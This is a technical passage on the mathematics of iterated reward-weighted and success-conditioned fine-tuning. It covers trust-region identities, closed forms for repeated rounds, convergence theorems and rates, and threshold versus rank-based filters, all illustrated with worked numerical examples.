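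The proof for a single state uses the fact that the advantage averages to zero under $\pi_0$. The estimated improvement divided by $V$ therefore equals the average of $(\pi/\pi_0-1)(A/V)$ under $\pi_0$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. The constraint caps the first factor's size at $\sqrt{I}$, and the second factor's size is exactly $\sqrt{I}$. The average is therefore largest when the two factors are equal, and setting $\pi/\pi_0-1=A/V$ gives the formula for $\pi_+$.

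The same calculation shows that three quantities are equal at every state:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_+}[A(s,a)]}{V(s)}=\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi_0)=I(s)$$

The first quantity is the relative advantage of the new policy, the second measures how far the policy has moved, and the third depends only on the old policy. If we treat the rewards in the three-output example as probabilities of success, all three equal 0.034, the same 3.4% gain as before. In tasks with several steps, the true relative improvement from a state is at least this large, because the policy also acts better at later steps.

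### A round that hardly moves

Russo illustrates the identity with a two-armed bandit, a problem in which the policy chooses once between two options, called arms. The first arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the second with probability 0.505. The initial policy picks each arm half the time, so it succeeds half the time.

Among the successful runs, 49.5% used the first arm and 50.5% used the second, so those become the new probabilities of choosing each arm. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always choosing the second arm would give 0.505, so one round closes only 1% of the gap. The action-influence is 0.0001, which equals the relative gain in success rate.

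The new policy differs little from the old one and is barely better. Russo argues that when exact success conditioning fails, it does so by staying close to the old policy rather than by moving to worse actions.

The identity also suggests a way to estimate improvement before deployment, without new samples or scores. Developers can run the old and new models on held-out successful answers, compute the chi-squared divergence between their next-token distributions at each position, sum it over each answer, and average the sums across answers. The divergence must be computed over all possible next tokens, because using only those in the successful answers biases the estimate. However, the equality holds for exact success conditioning, and a model that has memorized its training set has also diverged far from the old one. Russo leaves open how useful the measure is in realistic training.

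### Chi-squared and KL limits

The best-known trust-region method, TRPO, and its widely used approximation, PPO, limit a KL divergence instead. TRPO constrains $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the old policy's actions. A rare action has very little weight in that average, so making it common increases the divergence mainly by taking probability from the other actions. Removing an action that the old policy took makes the divergence infinite.

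A third method, MDPO, reverses the order and limits $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. Raising a rare action's probability adds more to the divergence in this order, but the amount grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, whereas chi-squared squares that ratio. The table compares the divergences produced by three changes, with any other actions keeping their relative proportions.

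| Change | Chi-squared | MDPO's KL | TRPO's KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an action from 1% to 20% | 3.6 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Raise an action from 0.01% to 20% | 400 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| Drop one of two equally likely actions | 1 | 0.69 | Infinite |

Russo proves a general version of the comparison with MDPO. Under a fixed limit on the divergence, an action's probability can rise from a small $\delta$ to roughly $\sqrt{\delta}$ with chi-squared and roughly $1/\log(1/\delta)$ with MDPO's divergence. With a limit of 1, a one-in-a-million action could reach a probability of about 0.1% with chi-squared and nearly 10% with MDPO's divergence.

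The theorem makes success conditioning sound safer than it is, because the radius comes from the same data as the update and expands when rare actions are the ones that succeed. If 1% of a model's outputs pass a yes/no filter, the action-influence over whole outputs is 99, and the constraint lets the model put all its probability on that 1%. Half the step would solve the same problem with a quarter of the radius, so the theorem supports the direction of the step more than its length. Russo calls the method "conservative", which is accurate in that the policy never moves further, in chi-squared, than it improves, but the movement can still be large.

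Bayes' rule gives a firmer limit. Since $Q$ cannot exceed 1, one round can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/V$. If each action is a whole output and the filter passes a fraction $q$ of outputs, this is the $1/q$ bound of a quantilizer.

### When success comes from luck

Several papers from 2022 are much less favourable to imitating success. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling task with three actions, which the initial policy takes equally often. One action always earns 1. Another earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third of the runs that earned exactly 1 used this gamble, so a policy that imitates those runs also gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would not help, because selection removes the runs where the gamble lost.

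Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy reliably reaches its goal only if selecting for the goal leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Their alternative, ESPER, groups runs so that the grouping carries no information about the environment's random events, then trains the policy on each group's average return. On the gambling task, ESPER earned 1.0, compared with −0.02 for a Decision Transformer, a model that chooses actions given a target return. On the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum score is 1, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer scored 0.57.

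In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) prove that imitating high-return runs gives a near-optimal policy if the environment is nearly deterministic and enough runs in the data reach the target return. When the target return is rare, even a little randomness can greatly lower the policy's average return. Suppose one action always earns 0.99, while another earns 1 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. Only the second action ever earns 1, so a policy that imitates the runs with a return of 1 always chooses it and averages 0.01.

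Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) find a different problem, which does not depend on luck, in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*. They study policies that learn several tasks at once by treating each run as a success at whatever it happened to achieve. This relabelling mixes actions that the policy took while attempting different tasks. In one of their examples, the mixing outweighs the benefit of selection and lowers the reward by 13%. Correcting for it improved the median result by only 3% on standard benchmark tasks, but by 149% and 62% on versions with skewed actions or goals. When there is only one desired outcome, the mixing disappears, and they show that the method then reduces to reward-weighted regression, which does improve the policy. This objection therefore does not apply to loops such as ReST-EM, which discard a wrong solution instead of relabelling it as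 the right solution to another problem.

Russo replies that these failures come from a mismatch between what counts as success and what the developers want to maximize. In the gambling task, the filter selects for earning exactly 1, but the evaluation uses average earnings. Return thresholds can create the same mismatch. To avoid it, Russo rescales returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each run a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The probability of success then equals the expected rescaled return, so the improvement guarantee applies.

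The new labels reverse the outcome of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example. If the initial policy takes both actions equally often, 99% of the successes now come from the action that always earns 0.99. One round of imitation then raises the average return from 0.5 to 0.98, instead of lowering it to 0.01.

The reply answers the charge that imitating success makes a policy worse, but one round can still end far from the optimum. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action succeeds 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, but the initial policy takes the good action only 1% of the time. The two actions therefore produce equally many successes, and imitation leads to an even split. The success rate rises from 2% to 50%, still well short of the available 99%. The reply also depends on the success criterion matching the true goal, which it does not when a verifier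 accepts wrong answers.

### Text generation is deterministic

When a language model chooses a token, the next state is the old text with that token added. The environment adds no randomness, so Paster and colleagues' condition holds automatically. A model that learns the token choices in successful answers reproduces those answers with the right probabilities.

If an answer has two tokens, each of which the model gets right half the time, and the verifier requires both to be right, the base model succeeds 25% of the time. Every successful answer has two right tokens, so after an exact round the model always succeeds. The action-influence is 1 at each of the two steps on the successful path. The trust-region estimate adds these to get a relative gain of 2, which would be a success rate of 75%. The actual gain is larger because the new model reaches the second step with a right first token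 twice as often as the old one, and the estimate leaves out this increase.

Russo proves that imperfect training changes the model's success rate from that of $\pi_+$ by at most $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the excess fine-tuning loss per answer. $M$ measures how much more often successful runs visit a state than $\pi_+$ does, and it can be large when success requires luck. In text generation, each chosen token determines the next state, so $M=1$, and an excess loss of 0.02 nats per answer changes the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

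Luck matters again when something other than the model supplies part of the text. Paster and colleagues list conversation as an example of a random task, since the model doesn't control what the other person writes. Using a search engine also introduces luck, as do the noisy graders mentioned earlier.

### The limit applies to one step

In all of these results, $\pi_0$ is the policy that generated the round's samples. In the first round, $\pi_0$ is the base model, so the theorem measures how far training has moved the policy from the base model. In the second round, $\pi_0$ is the model produced by the first round, so the chi-squared constraint no longer refers to the base model. Russo leaves the convergence of repeated rounds as an open question.

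In the three-output example, C's probability can rise by a factor of at most 1.88 in the first round, which is 1 divided by the expected reward of 0.532, and at most 1.82 in the second. Each limit is relative to the model at the start of that round, so the theorem allows the increases over many rounds to multiply to a factor of 100, at which point the model always answers C.

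## Where repeated rounds lead

For a single prompt with weights that never change, one formula covers any number of exact rounds. The first round multiplies each output's probability by its weight and rescales. The second round does the same to the result, so each output has by then picked up its weight twice, and the two rescalings combine into one. After $t$ rounds,

$$p_t(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,w(y)^t}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{y'}p_0(y')\,w(y')^t$$

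The tilt $s$ therefore equals the number of rounds. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) proves a similar result by induction for flow-matching models, which generate data by gradually transforming random noise. The proof assumes that the model learns each round's target perfectly.

With the reward as the weight, the three-output example develops as follows.

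| Round | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence from the base model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.532 | 0 |
| 1 | 84.6% | 13.5% | 1.9% | 0.550 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% | 0.705 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 4.3% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 0.885 | 2.54 |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 9.4% | 90.6% | 0.981 | 4.09 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 4.61 |

No round even doubles the probability of any output, but after 20 rounds the model is most of the way to always answering C.

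B's probability rises at first and falls later, although its reward stays at 0.8. An output's probability rises in a round if its reward is above the model's current average, and falls if it is below. B peaks at 53% in round 8, when the average reward passes 0.8, and declines in every later round. Developers who stop at round 8 get a model that gives B, the second-best answer, more often than any other.

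Comparing two outputs shows why the base model's preferences give way. The rescaling cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p_t(C)}{p_t(A)}=\log\frac{p_0(C)}{p_0(A)}+t\,\log\frac{w(C)}{w(A)}$$

The base model contributes a fixed initial lead, while the weights' contribution grows by the same amount every round. A starts out 90 times as probable as C, a lead of 4.5 nats. Each round reduces this lead by 0.69 nats, so C overtakes A in round 7. B's initial lead over C is only 2.2 nats, but their rewards are closer, so each round reduces it by just 0.22 nats and C doesn't overtake B until round 10.

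### Gentler weights and more rounds

The formula also shows that milder selection slows the loop without changing where it ends. Running $t$ rounds with weight $w$ produces the same model as running one round with weight $w^t$. If the developers replace every weight with its square root, the loop takes exactly twice as many rounds to reach any given model. Any difference between the weights, however small, accumulates over the rounds. With weights of 1, 1.01 and 1.02 for A, B and C, the probability of C passes 90% in round 457 instead of round 20.

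We can put the same fact in terms of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers commonly maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The distribution that maximizes this objective is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Ferbach and colleagues observe that $t$ rounds with weight $e^{r}$ produce the same distribution with $\beta=1/t$. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ is therefore 1 after the first round, 0.1 after the tenth and 0.01 after the hundredth. For any other positive weight $w$, $\log w$ replaces the reward, so the round-10 model in the table maximizes the average of $\log w$ minus one tenth of the KL divergence.

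The number of rounds therefore controls how far the model can move from the original model. Stopping after a few exact rounds in effect imposes a KL penalty, and each further round weakens it.

### Answers made of many tokens

A language model learns next-token probabilities rather than a list of whole answers, but the formula still holds. Write $V(s)$ for the expected reward of an answer that begins with the text $s$. Because no randomness enters from outside, an exact round multiplies the probability of each token by the expected reward after that token, divided by the expected reward before it. Over an answer of $n$ tokens, the intermediate terms cancel:

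$$\frac{V(s_1)}{V(s_0)}\cdot\frac{V(s_2)}{V(s_1)}\cdots\frac{r(y)}{V(s_{n-1})}=\frac{r(y)}{V(s_0)}$$

Here $s_0$ is the prompt alone, so $V(s_0)$ is the model's expected reward. The result is the same factor that a round applies to a whole output. We can therefore treat the whole output as one choice and apply theorems about one-step problems, as long as the model writes all of the text.

The cancellation also resolves a concern about promising openings that the model cannot yet finish reliably. Suppose a model starts half of its solutions with a routine method, which always earns 0.5. The other half start with a better method, which earns 1 if the model continues it well and 0.1 otherwise. At first, the model continues it well only 10% of the time, so the better method averages 0.19.

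The better method's share falls from 50% to 28% in the first round. But the same round raises the frequency of its good continuations from 10% to 53%, which brings its average reward to 0.57. Its share recovers to 30% in round 2, 45% in round 3 and 62% in round 4. The early loss only delays the better method's rise, because complete solutions with a reward of 1 become more common relative to all others in every round.

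### Filters that compare outputs

The closed form requires each output to have the same weight in every round. The weights change between rounds when the filter compares outputs, as when a person picks one image out of $K$. An image with a moderate reward often wins against the base model's images but rarely against a later model's. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop still converges to the top reward for any $K \geq 2$.

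The proof starts from the one-round result that each round raises the average of $e^r$ by at least a fixed multiple of its variance. The average can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, where $r_*$ is the highest reward the base model can reach, so the total gain over all rounds is finite. The sum of the variances is therefore also finite, so the variance must shrink to zero.

A model can reach zero variance in reward without reaching the maximum reward $r_*$. If it always answers A, for example, its reward has no variance, and filtering can't change it. Ferbach and colleagues rule this out by showing that the probability of scoring within any given distance of $r_*$ never falls between rounds. While the average reward is well below $r_*$, the outputs that score near $r_*$ keep the variance above some minimum. Each round therefore raises the average by at least some minimum amount, which can happen only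 a finite number of times.

A separate theorem in the same paper identifies the distribution that remains. The chance that a person picks an output depends on that output only through its reward, so outputs with equal rewards always gain or lose by the same factor. The limit is the base model restricted to the top reward level:

$$p_*(y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_0(y)}{P_0(r=r_*)} & \text{if } r(y)=r_*\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

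The theorem assumes that the model can represent any distribution, that the reward has an upper limit, and that the base model gives the highest reward level a positive probability. The last assumption can fail for images. If the best image is a single point in a continuous space, the base model gives it zero probability. The average reward still approaches the maximum, but the model keeps concentrating around that point and never converges to a restricted version of the base model. Text with a maximum length has only finitely many possible outputs, so at least one output with positive probability must reach the top score.

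A small $K$ slows convergence but does not change the final result. In the three-output example, if people choose with probability proportional to $e^r$, then once C dominates, B loses about 18% of its probability per round when $K$ is very large and about 10% when $K = 2$.

### Tasks with random outcomes

Weights also change between rounds in tasks with several steps. An action's weight is then its $Q$ value, the expected return after taking it, which depends on how well the policy acts later. When the environment responds randomly, we cannot treat a whole run as one choice, because the policy does not control all of it. The earlier concern about promising openings therefore applies here too, since the loop might permanently suppress a good action before the policy learns to follow it up.

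Štrupl and colleagues prove that it does not. They assume that every reward is positive, that the initial policy gives every action a nonzero probability, and that the policy can represent any distribution. They also assume that future rewards count for less than present ones and that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action. Their proof for reward-weighted regression has three stages.

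1. No round lowers the expected return from any state, and the return has an upper limit. The $Q$ values therefore rise toward limiting values.
2. Once the $Q$ values are close to those limits, an action that is clearly worse than the best one loses ground to it by at least a fixed factor in every round. Earlier rounds may have given the worse action an advantage, but a finite advantage cannot survive unlimited repetition.
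3. The limiting policy therefore takes only actions that are best given its own later behaviour. This condition is the Bellman optimality equation, which only the optimal values satisfy.

In an experiment that illustrates the theorem, an agent has to cross a grid of four rooms. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0.001 for every other move. Averaged over 100 random initial policies, the agent's return approaches the optimum smoothly. The program calculates the $Q$ values from the rules of the grid instead of estimating them from sampled runs, so the experiment shows the exact update and doesn't test what happens with limited data.

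Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning converges. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) gives a similar answer for this case. The policy's value converges to that of the best policy that uses only the initial policy's actions. The result requires finitely many states and actions, well-defined expected returns, and a positive expected return from every state under the initial policy. It allows rewards of zero and actions that the initial policy never takes.

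Part of their proof makes it unusually clear how the base model drops out. For a single prompt, the expected reward after $j$ rounds is $Z_{j+1}/Z_j$. Multiplying the expected rewards of the base model and its first $k$ successors therefore cancels everything except the last term:

$$\prod_{j=0}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{p_j}[r]=\sum_y p_0(y)\,r(y)^{k+1}\ge p_0(C)$$

The inequality holds because C has a reward of 1, so its term in the sum never shrinks. In the example, the product can never fall below 0.01. If the first 90 models all had expected rewards below 0.95, the product would be below 0.0099, which is impossible. So the expected reward must reach 0.95 by round 89. The same reasoning works for any level below 1.

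The geometric mean of the first $n$ expected rewards is at least $0.01^{1/n}$. This bound is 0.63 for the first 10 models, 0.955 for the first 100 and 0.995 for the first 1,000. It approaches 1 because the base probability of C enters it as a positive constant, and the $n$th root of a positive constant approaches 1 as $n$ grows. For tasks with several steps, Brun and Sun use the same averaging at each state to show that the policy's average action becomes as good as its best one. They then complete the proof with the Bellman equation, as Štrupl and colleagues do.

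All these theorems assume that the model fits each round's target exactly. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) instead analyses gradient steps, with several updates on each set of samples before the policy generates new ones. It proves that a policy choosing among finitely many actions also converges to putting all its probability on the best action. An exact fit in every round is therefore not necessary for this convergence, at least in this simple setting.

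### Rates of convergence

For one-step problems with rewards between 0 and 1, Brun and Sun give an explicit number of rounds. Let $D$ be the base probability of all the top-scoring outputs together, and $E$ the top reward divided by the next-highest reward. The expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the top after $t$ rounds if

$$t\ge\min\left\{\frac{1}{\log E}\log\frac{1-D}{D\,\varepsilon},\;\frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

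The first expression comes from the closed form. Each round shrinks the probability of every other output relative to the top-scoring outputs by a factor of at least $E$. After $t$ rounds, the other outputs together are at most $(1-D)/(D\,E^t)$ times as probable as the top ones, and each has a reward at most 1 below theirs. The second expression comes from the product argument.

In the three-output example, $D$ is 0.01 and $E$ is 1.25. For a gap of 0.05, the first expression is 34.02 and the second is 92.1, so the theorem guarantees the result from round 35 onward. The actual loop reaches it in round 15, with a gap of 0.049.

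The guarantee is loose because it counts every inferior output as a total failure that fades as slowly as B. But B falls short by only 0.2, and A, which is far more common at the start, fades much faster. Using the actual shortfalls and fading rates of A and B lowers the bound to round 17.

When the second-best reward gets close to the best, $E$ approaches 1 and the first expression grows without limit. The second expression doesn't depend on $E$, so it stays finite. This is possible because a near-tie matters less to the average reward. A model that mostly gives an answer worth 0.99 is already within about 0.01 of the maximum reward, even if it will take hundreds more rounds to switch to the best answer.

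The ratio $E$ also explains the slowdown from adding a constant to the rewards. Adding 10 to every reward in the example lowers $E$ from 1.25 to about 1.02. C then needs 120 rounds instead of 10 to overtake B.

Štrupl and colleagues cover tasks with many steps, but their rate applies only after an unspecified number of rounds. From then on, the gap stays below a bound that is multiplied by $2\lambda/(0.9+1.1\lambda)$ each round, where $\lambda$ is the largest ratio between the value of an inferior action and that of the best action in the same state. With $\lambda=0.8$, this factor is 0.90, whereas the gap in the three-output example is eventually multiplied by 0.8 each round.

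They also show that the loop cannot in general shrink the gap to the optimum by more than a constant factor per round, and sometimes progress is slower. With two actions worth 2 and 1, the gap eventually halves each round. If the policy starts with an even split, it is within 0.001 of the optimum after ten rounds. In their other example, the actions are the real numbers from 0 to 1, and each action $a$ is worth $a+1$. Starting from a uniform policy, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. It is still 0.17 after ten rounds and 0.02 after a hundred.

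The difference arises because a continuous range has no second-best action. However close the policy gets to the best action, there are still slightly worse alternatives that lose probability very slowly. Much the same happens with a language model when the reward model gives thousands of answers nearly identical scores, although the number of possible answers is finite.

For many-step tasks with discounted future rewards, Brun and Sun bound the number of rounds by a constant times $(1/\varepsilon)^p$, where the exponent $p$ depends on the task and can be very large. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and, in the least favourable state, the best first action is worth 0.5 under the initial policy, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Their simplest formula then gives an exponent of about 98, so the bound guarantees a gap of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ only after more than $10^{98}$ rounds.

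That figure reflects how weak the bound is more than how the loop behaves. Brun and Sun note that these are worst-case limits and that typical tasks may converge faster. They also point out that standard planning methods have much better guarantees, and that a one-step problem with known rewards can be solved in a single step by choosing the best action. In their view, slow convergence has the advantage of avoiding drastic changes. It also keeps every action in use, so that later samples can still reveal each action's value. The loop and the faster methods still aim for the same maximum within the initial support.

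### What survives of the base model

With enough exact rounds, the base model's preferences between outputs with different rewards disappear. The base model still determines which outputs are possible and the proportions among those tied for the highest reward, and it affects how long convergence takes.

The loop can converge only to outputs in the base model's support, meaning those it gives a nonzero probability. If the base model gave C a probability of zero, the loop would converge to B and stay at a reward of 0.8. Brun and Sun list this as a source of stability, because the loop can never introduce an action that the initial policy did not take. The protection is weak for a language model, which gives every string some probability. In exact rounds, the loop can converge to an exploit even if the base model would write it only once in a billion answers.

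Programs with equal scores keep the same relative probabilities they had in the base model. Suppose another program also passes all the tests and has a base probability of 0.1%, compared with 1% for C. C stays ten times as probable in every round, so the probabilities converge to 91% for C and 9% for the other program. If C is correct and the other program is an exploit, the correct program keeps this advantage permanently, but only if the scores are exactly equal. If C failed one test in a hundred and scored 0.99, the exploit would overtake it in round 230, and the exploit's probability would eventually approach 100%.

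How much variety survives also depends on how many outputs tie for the highest reward. Ferbach and colleagues warn that a model retrained on its own selected outputs will lose diversity and collapse to the highest-reward samples. *SIFR* (2026) lists such a collapse as one of two reasons why iterative reward fine-tuning fails in practice for rectified-flow models, a close relative of flow matching. The other is that positive weights give the model no direct signal to make poor samples less probable. Exact rounds avoid this second problem because rescaling automatically lowers the probability of poor samples, but they do not avoid the collapse. With a yes/no filter, all passing outputs tie, so their variety survives and the loop reaches its limit after one exact round. If a reward model never gives two answers the same score, repeated rounds leave only one answer per prompt.

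The complete outputs that remain keep their base proportions relative to each other, but the intermediate choices do not. Suppose a model starts half of its solutions with algebra, which succeeds 50% of the time, and half with trial and error, which succeeds 10% of the time. If the model is restricted to correct solutions, 83% of them start with algebra. Both openings now always lead to success, so they are tied, but they are no longer equally likely. For tasks with random outcomes, Štrupl and colleagues prove only that all the probability ends up on the best actions. Their theorem doesn't determine how the probability is divided among tied actions, or whether that division ever settles.

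The restricted base model also has the guarantee of a quantilizer with $q=D$, since it makes no output more than $1/D$ times as probable as it was under the base model. The fraction $D$ depends on how rarely the base model produces a top-scoring output, so developers do not choose it, and using a mild filter in each round does not raise it. If the best-scoring output had a base probability of one in a million, the guarantee would allow its probability to increase by a factor of a million and would be close to worthless.

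Such a rare output takes only a little longer to dominate, because the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of one over its base probability. The table shows when C overtakes B for different base probabilities of C, with B's kept at 9%.

| Base probability of C | Round in which C overtakes B |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31 |
| 1 in a million | 52 |
| 1 in a trillion | 114 |

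Making C ten times rarer adds only about ten rounds. The last rows depend heavily on assuming unlimited samples, since a real batch would almost never contain an output with a probability of one in a trillion.

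## Fixed thresholds and rank-based filters

Repetition strengthens selection only while the outputs that the model produces still have different weights. A fixed-threshold filter keeps every output whose reward reaches a preset level, so after one exact round all the remaining outputs have the same weight. In the three-output example, a threshold of 0.7 removes A and keeps B and C in their original proportions, 90% to 10%. Every sample passes in round 2, so the training data has the same distribution as the model that produced it, and fine-tuning does not change the model. The expected reward stays at 0.82, and C stays at 10%.

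Mathematicians call such an operation idempotent, meaning that a second application adds nothing to the first. The closed form from the previous section shows why. Any power of 1 is 1 and any positive power of 0 is 0, so for every $t\ge 1$

$$p_t(y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_0(y)}{P_0(r\ge\tau)} & \text{if } r(y)\ge\tau\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. The tilt still counts the rounds, but it no longer has any effect.

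A filter with fixed weights is idempotent (repeating it changes nothing further) exactly when all its nonzero weights are equal. Small departures from this can slow convergence or change the final result. If the filter lets through a tenth of the A's, A's share is 47% after round 1, 8% after round 2 and 0.9% after round 3, so the loop approaches the 90/10 split gradually. If the filter blocks A completely but gives C 1% more weight than B, C overtakes B in round 221 and eventually takes over entirely.

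Idempotence also preserves the quantilizer's guarantee. Ten percent of the base model's outputs score at least 0.7, so however long the loop runs, no output becomes more than ten times as probable as it was at the start, and the KL divergence from the base model stays at 2.3 nats. But the developers choose the threshold, not the fraction of outputs that pass it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves only C and loosens the limit to a factor of 100.

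Dai and Du (2026) derive the same distribution from the RLHF objective in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. With a pass/fail reward, the best model approaches the base model restricted to passing outputs as the penalty coefficient goes to zero.

### A threshold as a different goal

The threshold of 0.7 raised the expected reward by 0.288 in one round, while weighting by the reward itself raised it by only 0.018. Russo explains such differences by treating the threshold as a proxy reward, a substitute for the quantity that the developers care about. Let $I$ be the action-influence under the true reward and $\tilde I$ the same quantity under the proxy. At any state, the two one-round improvements, both measured by the true reward, have the ratio

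$$\frac{\text{improvement with the proxy}}{\text{improvement with the true reward}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}}\times\text{correlation}$$

The correlation, which Russo calls alignment, is between the true and proxy advantages of the actions that the old policy takes. In the example, $I$ is 0.034 and $\tilde I$ is 9, so $\sqrt{\tilde I / I}$ is 16.3. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.98 gives about 16, which matches the sixteenfold difference in the gains.

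The proxy goal is to score at least 0.7, which both B and C achieve, so the first round is effective but later rounds bring no further improvement. Weighting by reward starts slowly, but its expected reward passes 0.82 in round 8 and continues toward 1. Developers who only want a program that passes most of its tests may prefer the threshold, since it doesn't change the relative probabilities the base model assigns to acceptable programs.

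For a single prompt with fixed scores, conditioning on a higher reward cannot lower the average reward, but it can when rewards are random. Russo illustrates this with a bandit that has 100 arms, all equally likely to be chosen at first. One arm gives a reward of about 0.9 with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards cluster near 0 and 1. Moderate to high thresholds work much better than conditioning on the true reward, because the good arm usually exceeds them and the others often don't. At extreme thresholds, the policy gets worse because the volatile arms exceed the threshold more often than the good one.

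In a slightly simplified version, the 99 ordinary arms all follow Beta(0.5, 0.5), the middle of the range that Russo uses, and the good arm follows Beta(18, 2), as in the original. The initial policy has an average reward of 0.504.

| What counts as success | Probability of the good arm after one round | Change in the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success with probability equal to the reward | 1.8% | +0.003 |
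| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | +0.008 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | −0.003 |

Gulcehre and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their description of ReST but treat translation as a deterministic task, where it does not arise.

### One threshold for many prompts

A reliable yes/no verifier is a fixed threshold, so the exact version of ReST-EM finishes in one round. Any benefit from later rounds must come from finite samples, imperfect fitting or generalization between prompts. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with the larger PaLM 2 model, accuracy on the MATH test set was 41.9% after three rounds and 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, so most of the result did not depend on repetition.

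Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, study the fixed threshold across a whole distribution of questions. They note that unlimited samples would guarantee an expected reward of at least $\tau$ after one round, whatever the starting model. Because this contradicts experience, they derive a bound for limited data. Suppose that the model attempts each question up to $m$ times and the developers keep the first answer that passes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the next model's expected reward $V$ satisfies

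$$V\ge\tau\left(1-\frac{Z_m}{\alpha_m}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of accepted answers and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that fine-tuning could produce (assumed finite). $Z_m$ is the probability that at least one of the $m$ attempts passes, averaged over all questions, and $\alpha_m$ is that probability for the hardest question.

The ratio $Z_m/\alpha_m$ measures how unevenly the threshold treats the questions. If the model passes half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the ratio is 5 with one attempt per question. It falls to 1.7 with five attempts and to 1.07 with twenty, at which point the hard questions enter the training set almost as often as the easy ones. The theorem requires every question to have some chance of an accepted answer.

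Singh and colleagues limited the imbalance in another way, by sampling 32 solutions per MATH problem and keeping at most ten correct ones. Without the cap, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time would contribute nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time. The cap reduces that ratio to about three.

A single threshold also filters some prompts much more strictly than others. If 90% of the answers to a prompt pass, an exact round can increase an answer's probability by at most 11%, but if only one in a thousand passes, the probability can increase by a factor of up to 1,000. Ranking the answers to each prompt separately removes this difference. Dong and colleagues do this in RAFT, partly because reward models are usually trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so their scores may not be comparable across prompts.

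### Filters whose bar moves

A rank-based filter compares an output with the current model's other outputs, so the reward needed to pass rises as the model improves. Suppose no two outputs tie and the filter keeps the top fraction $q$. After one exact round, the model produces only the top fraction $q$ of the base model's outputs. The next round keeps the top fraction $q$ of those, which is the top $q^2$ of the base model's outputs, and after $t$ rounds only the top $q^t$ remains.

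Ten rounds of keeping the top half therefore leave the top 1/1,024. Each model is 0.69 nats from the one before it, but the last is 6.9 nats from the base model. If the filter keeps the top 10%, the quantilizer's $q$ falls from 0.1 after one round to one ten-billionth after ten, which makes the guarantee practically useless.

The same arithmetic makes the loop attractive to developers. Drawing one output from the base model's top 1/1,024 takes 1,024 attempts on average. The loop needs only two samples for each output it keeps in each of ten rounds, plus the compute for fine-tuning.

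Best-of-$n$ selection compounds in a similar way. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a base-model output scores at most $x$. The best of $n$ independent samples scores at most $x$ only if all of them do, which has probability $F(x)^n$. Applying best-of-$n$ to the new model raises that probability to the power $n$ again, so after $t$ exact rounds

$$P_t(r\le x)=F(x)^{n^t}$$

Repeating best-of-2 ten times is thus equivalent to taking the best of 1,024 samples from the base model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this rule.

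In the three-output example, C's probability after $t$ rounds of best-of-2 is $1-0.99^{2^t}$. The last column gives C's probability when each output is weighted by its reward.

| Round | A, best-of-2 | B, best-of-2 | C, best-of-2 | C, reward as weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 81% | 17.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 69.1% | 27.5% | 14.8% |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 7.6% | 92.4% | 34.9% |
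| 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | 48.7% |

The first round makes almost the same small change under both methods, so it is a poor guide to how fast each method moves later. When outputs are weighted by reward, C's probability relative to B's grows by a factor of 1.25 each round. Under best-of-2, C wins every comparison with B, and the combined probability of all outputs other than C is squared each round, falling from 7.6% in round 8 to 0.6% in round 9 and 0.003% in round 10.

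Ranking also ignores how far apart two rewards are. If B's reward were 0.999 instead of 0.8, the three best-of-2 columns would not change. Near-ties and added constants therefore don't slow the loop as they do in reward weighting. But a meaningless difference of 0.001 in a reward model's scores has the same effect as a real difference in quality.

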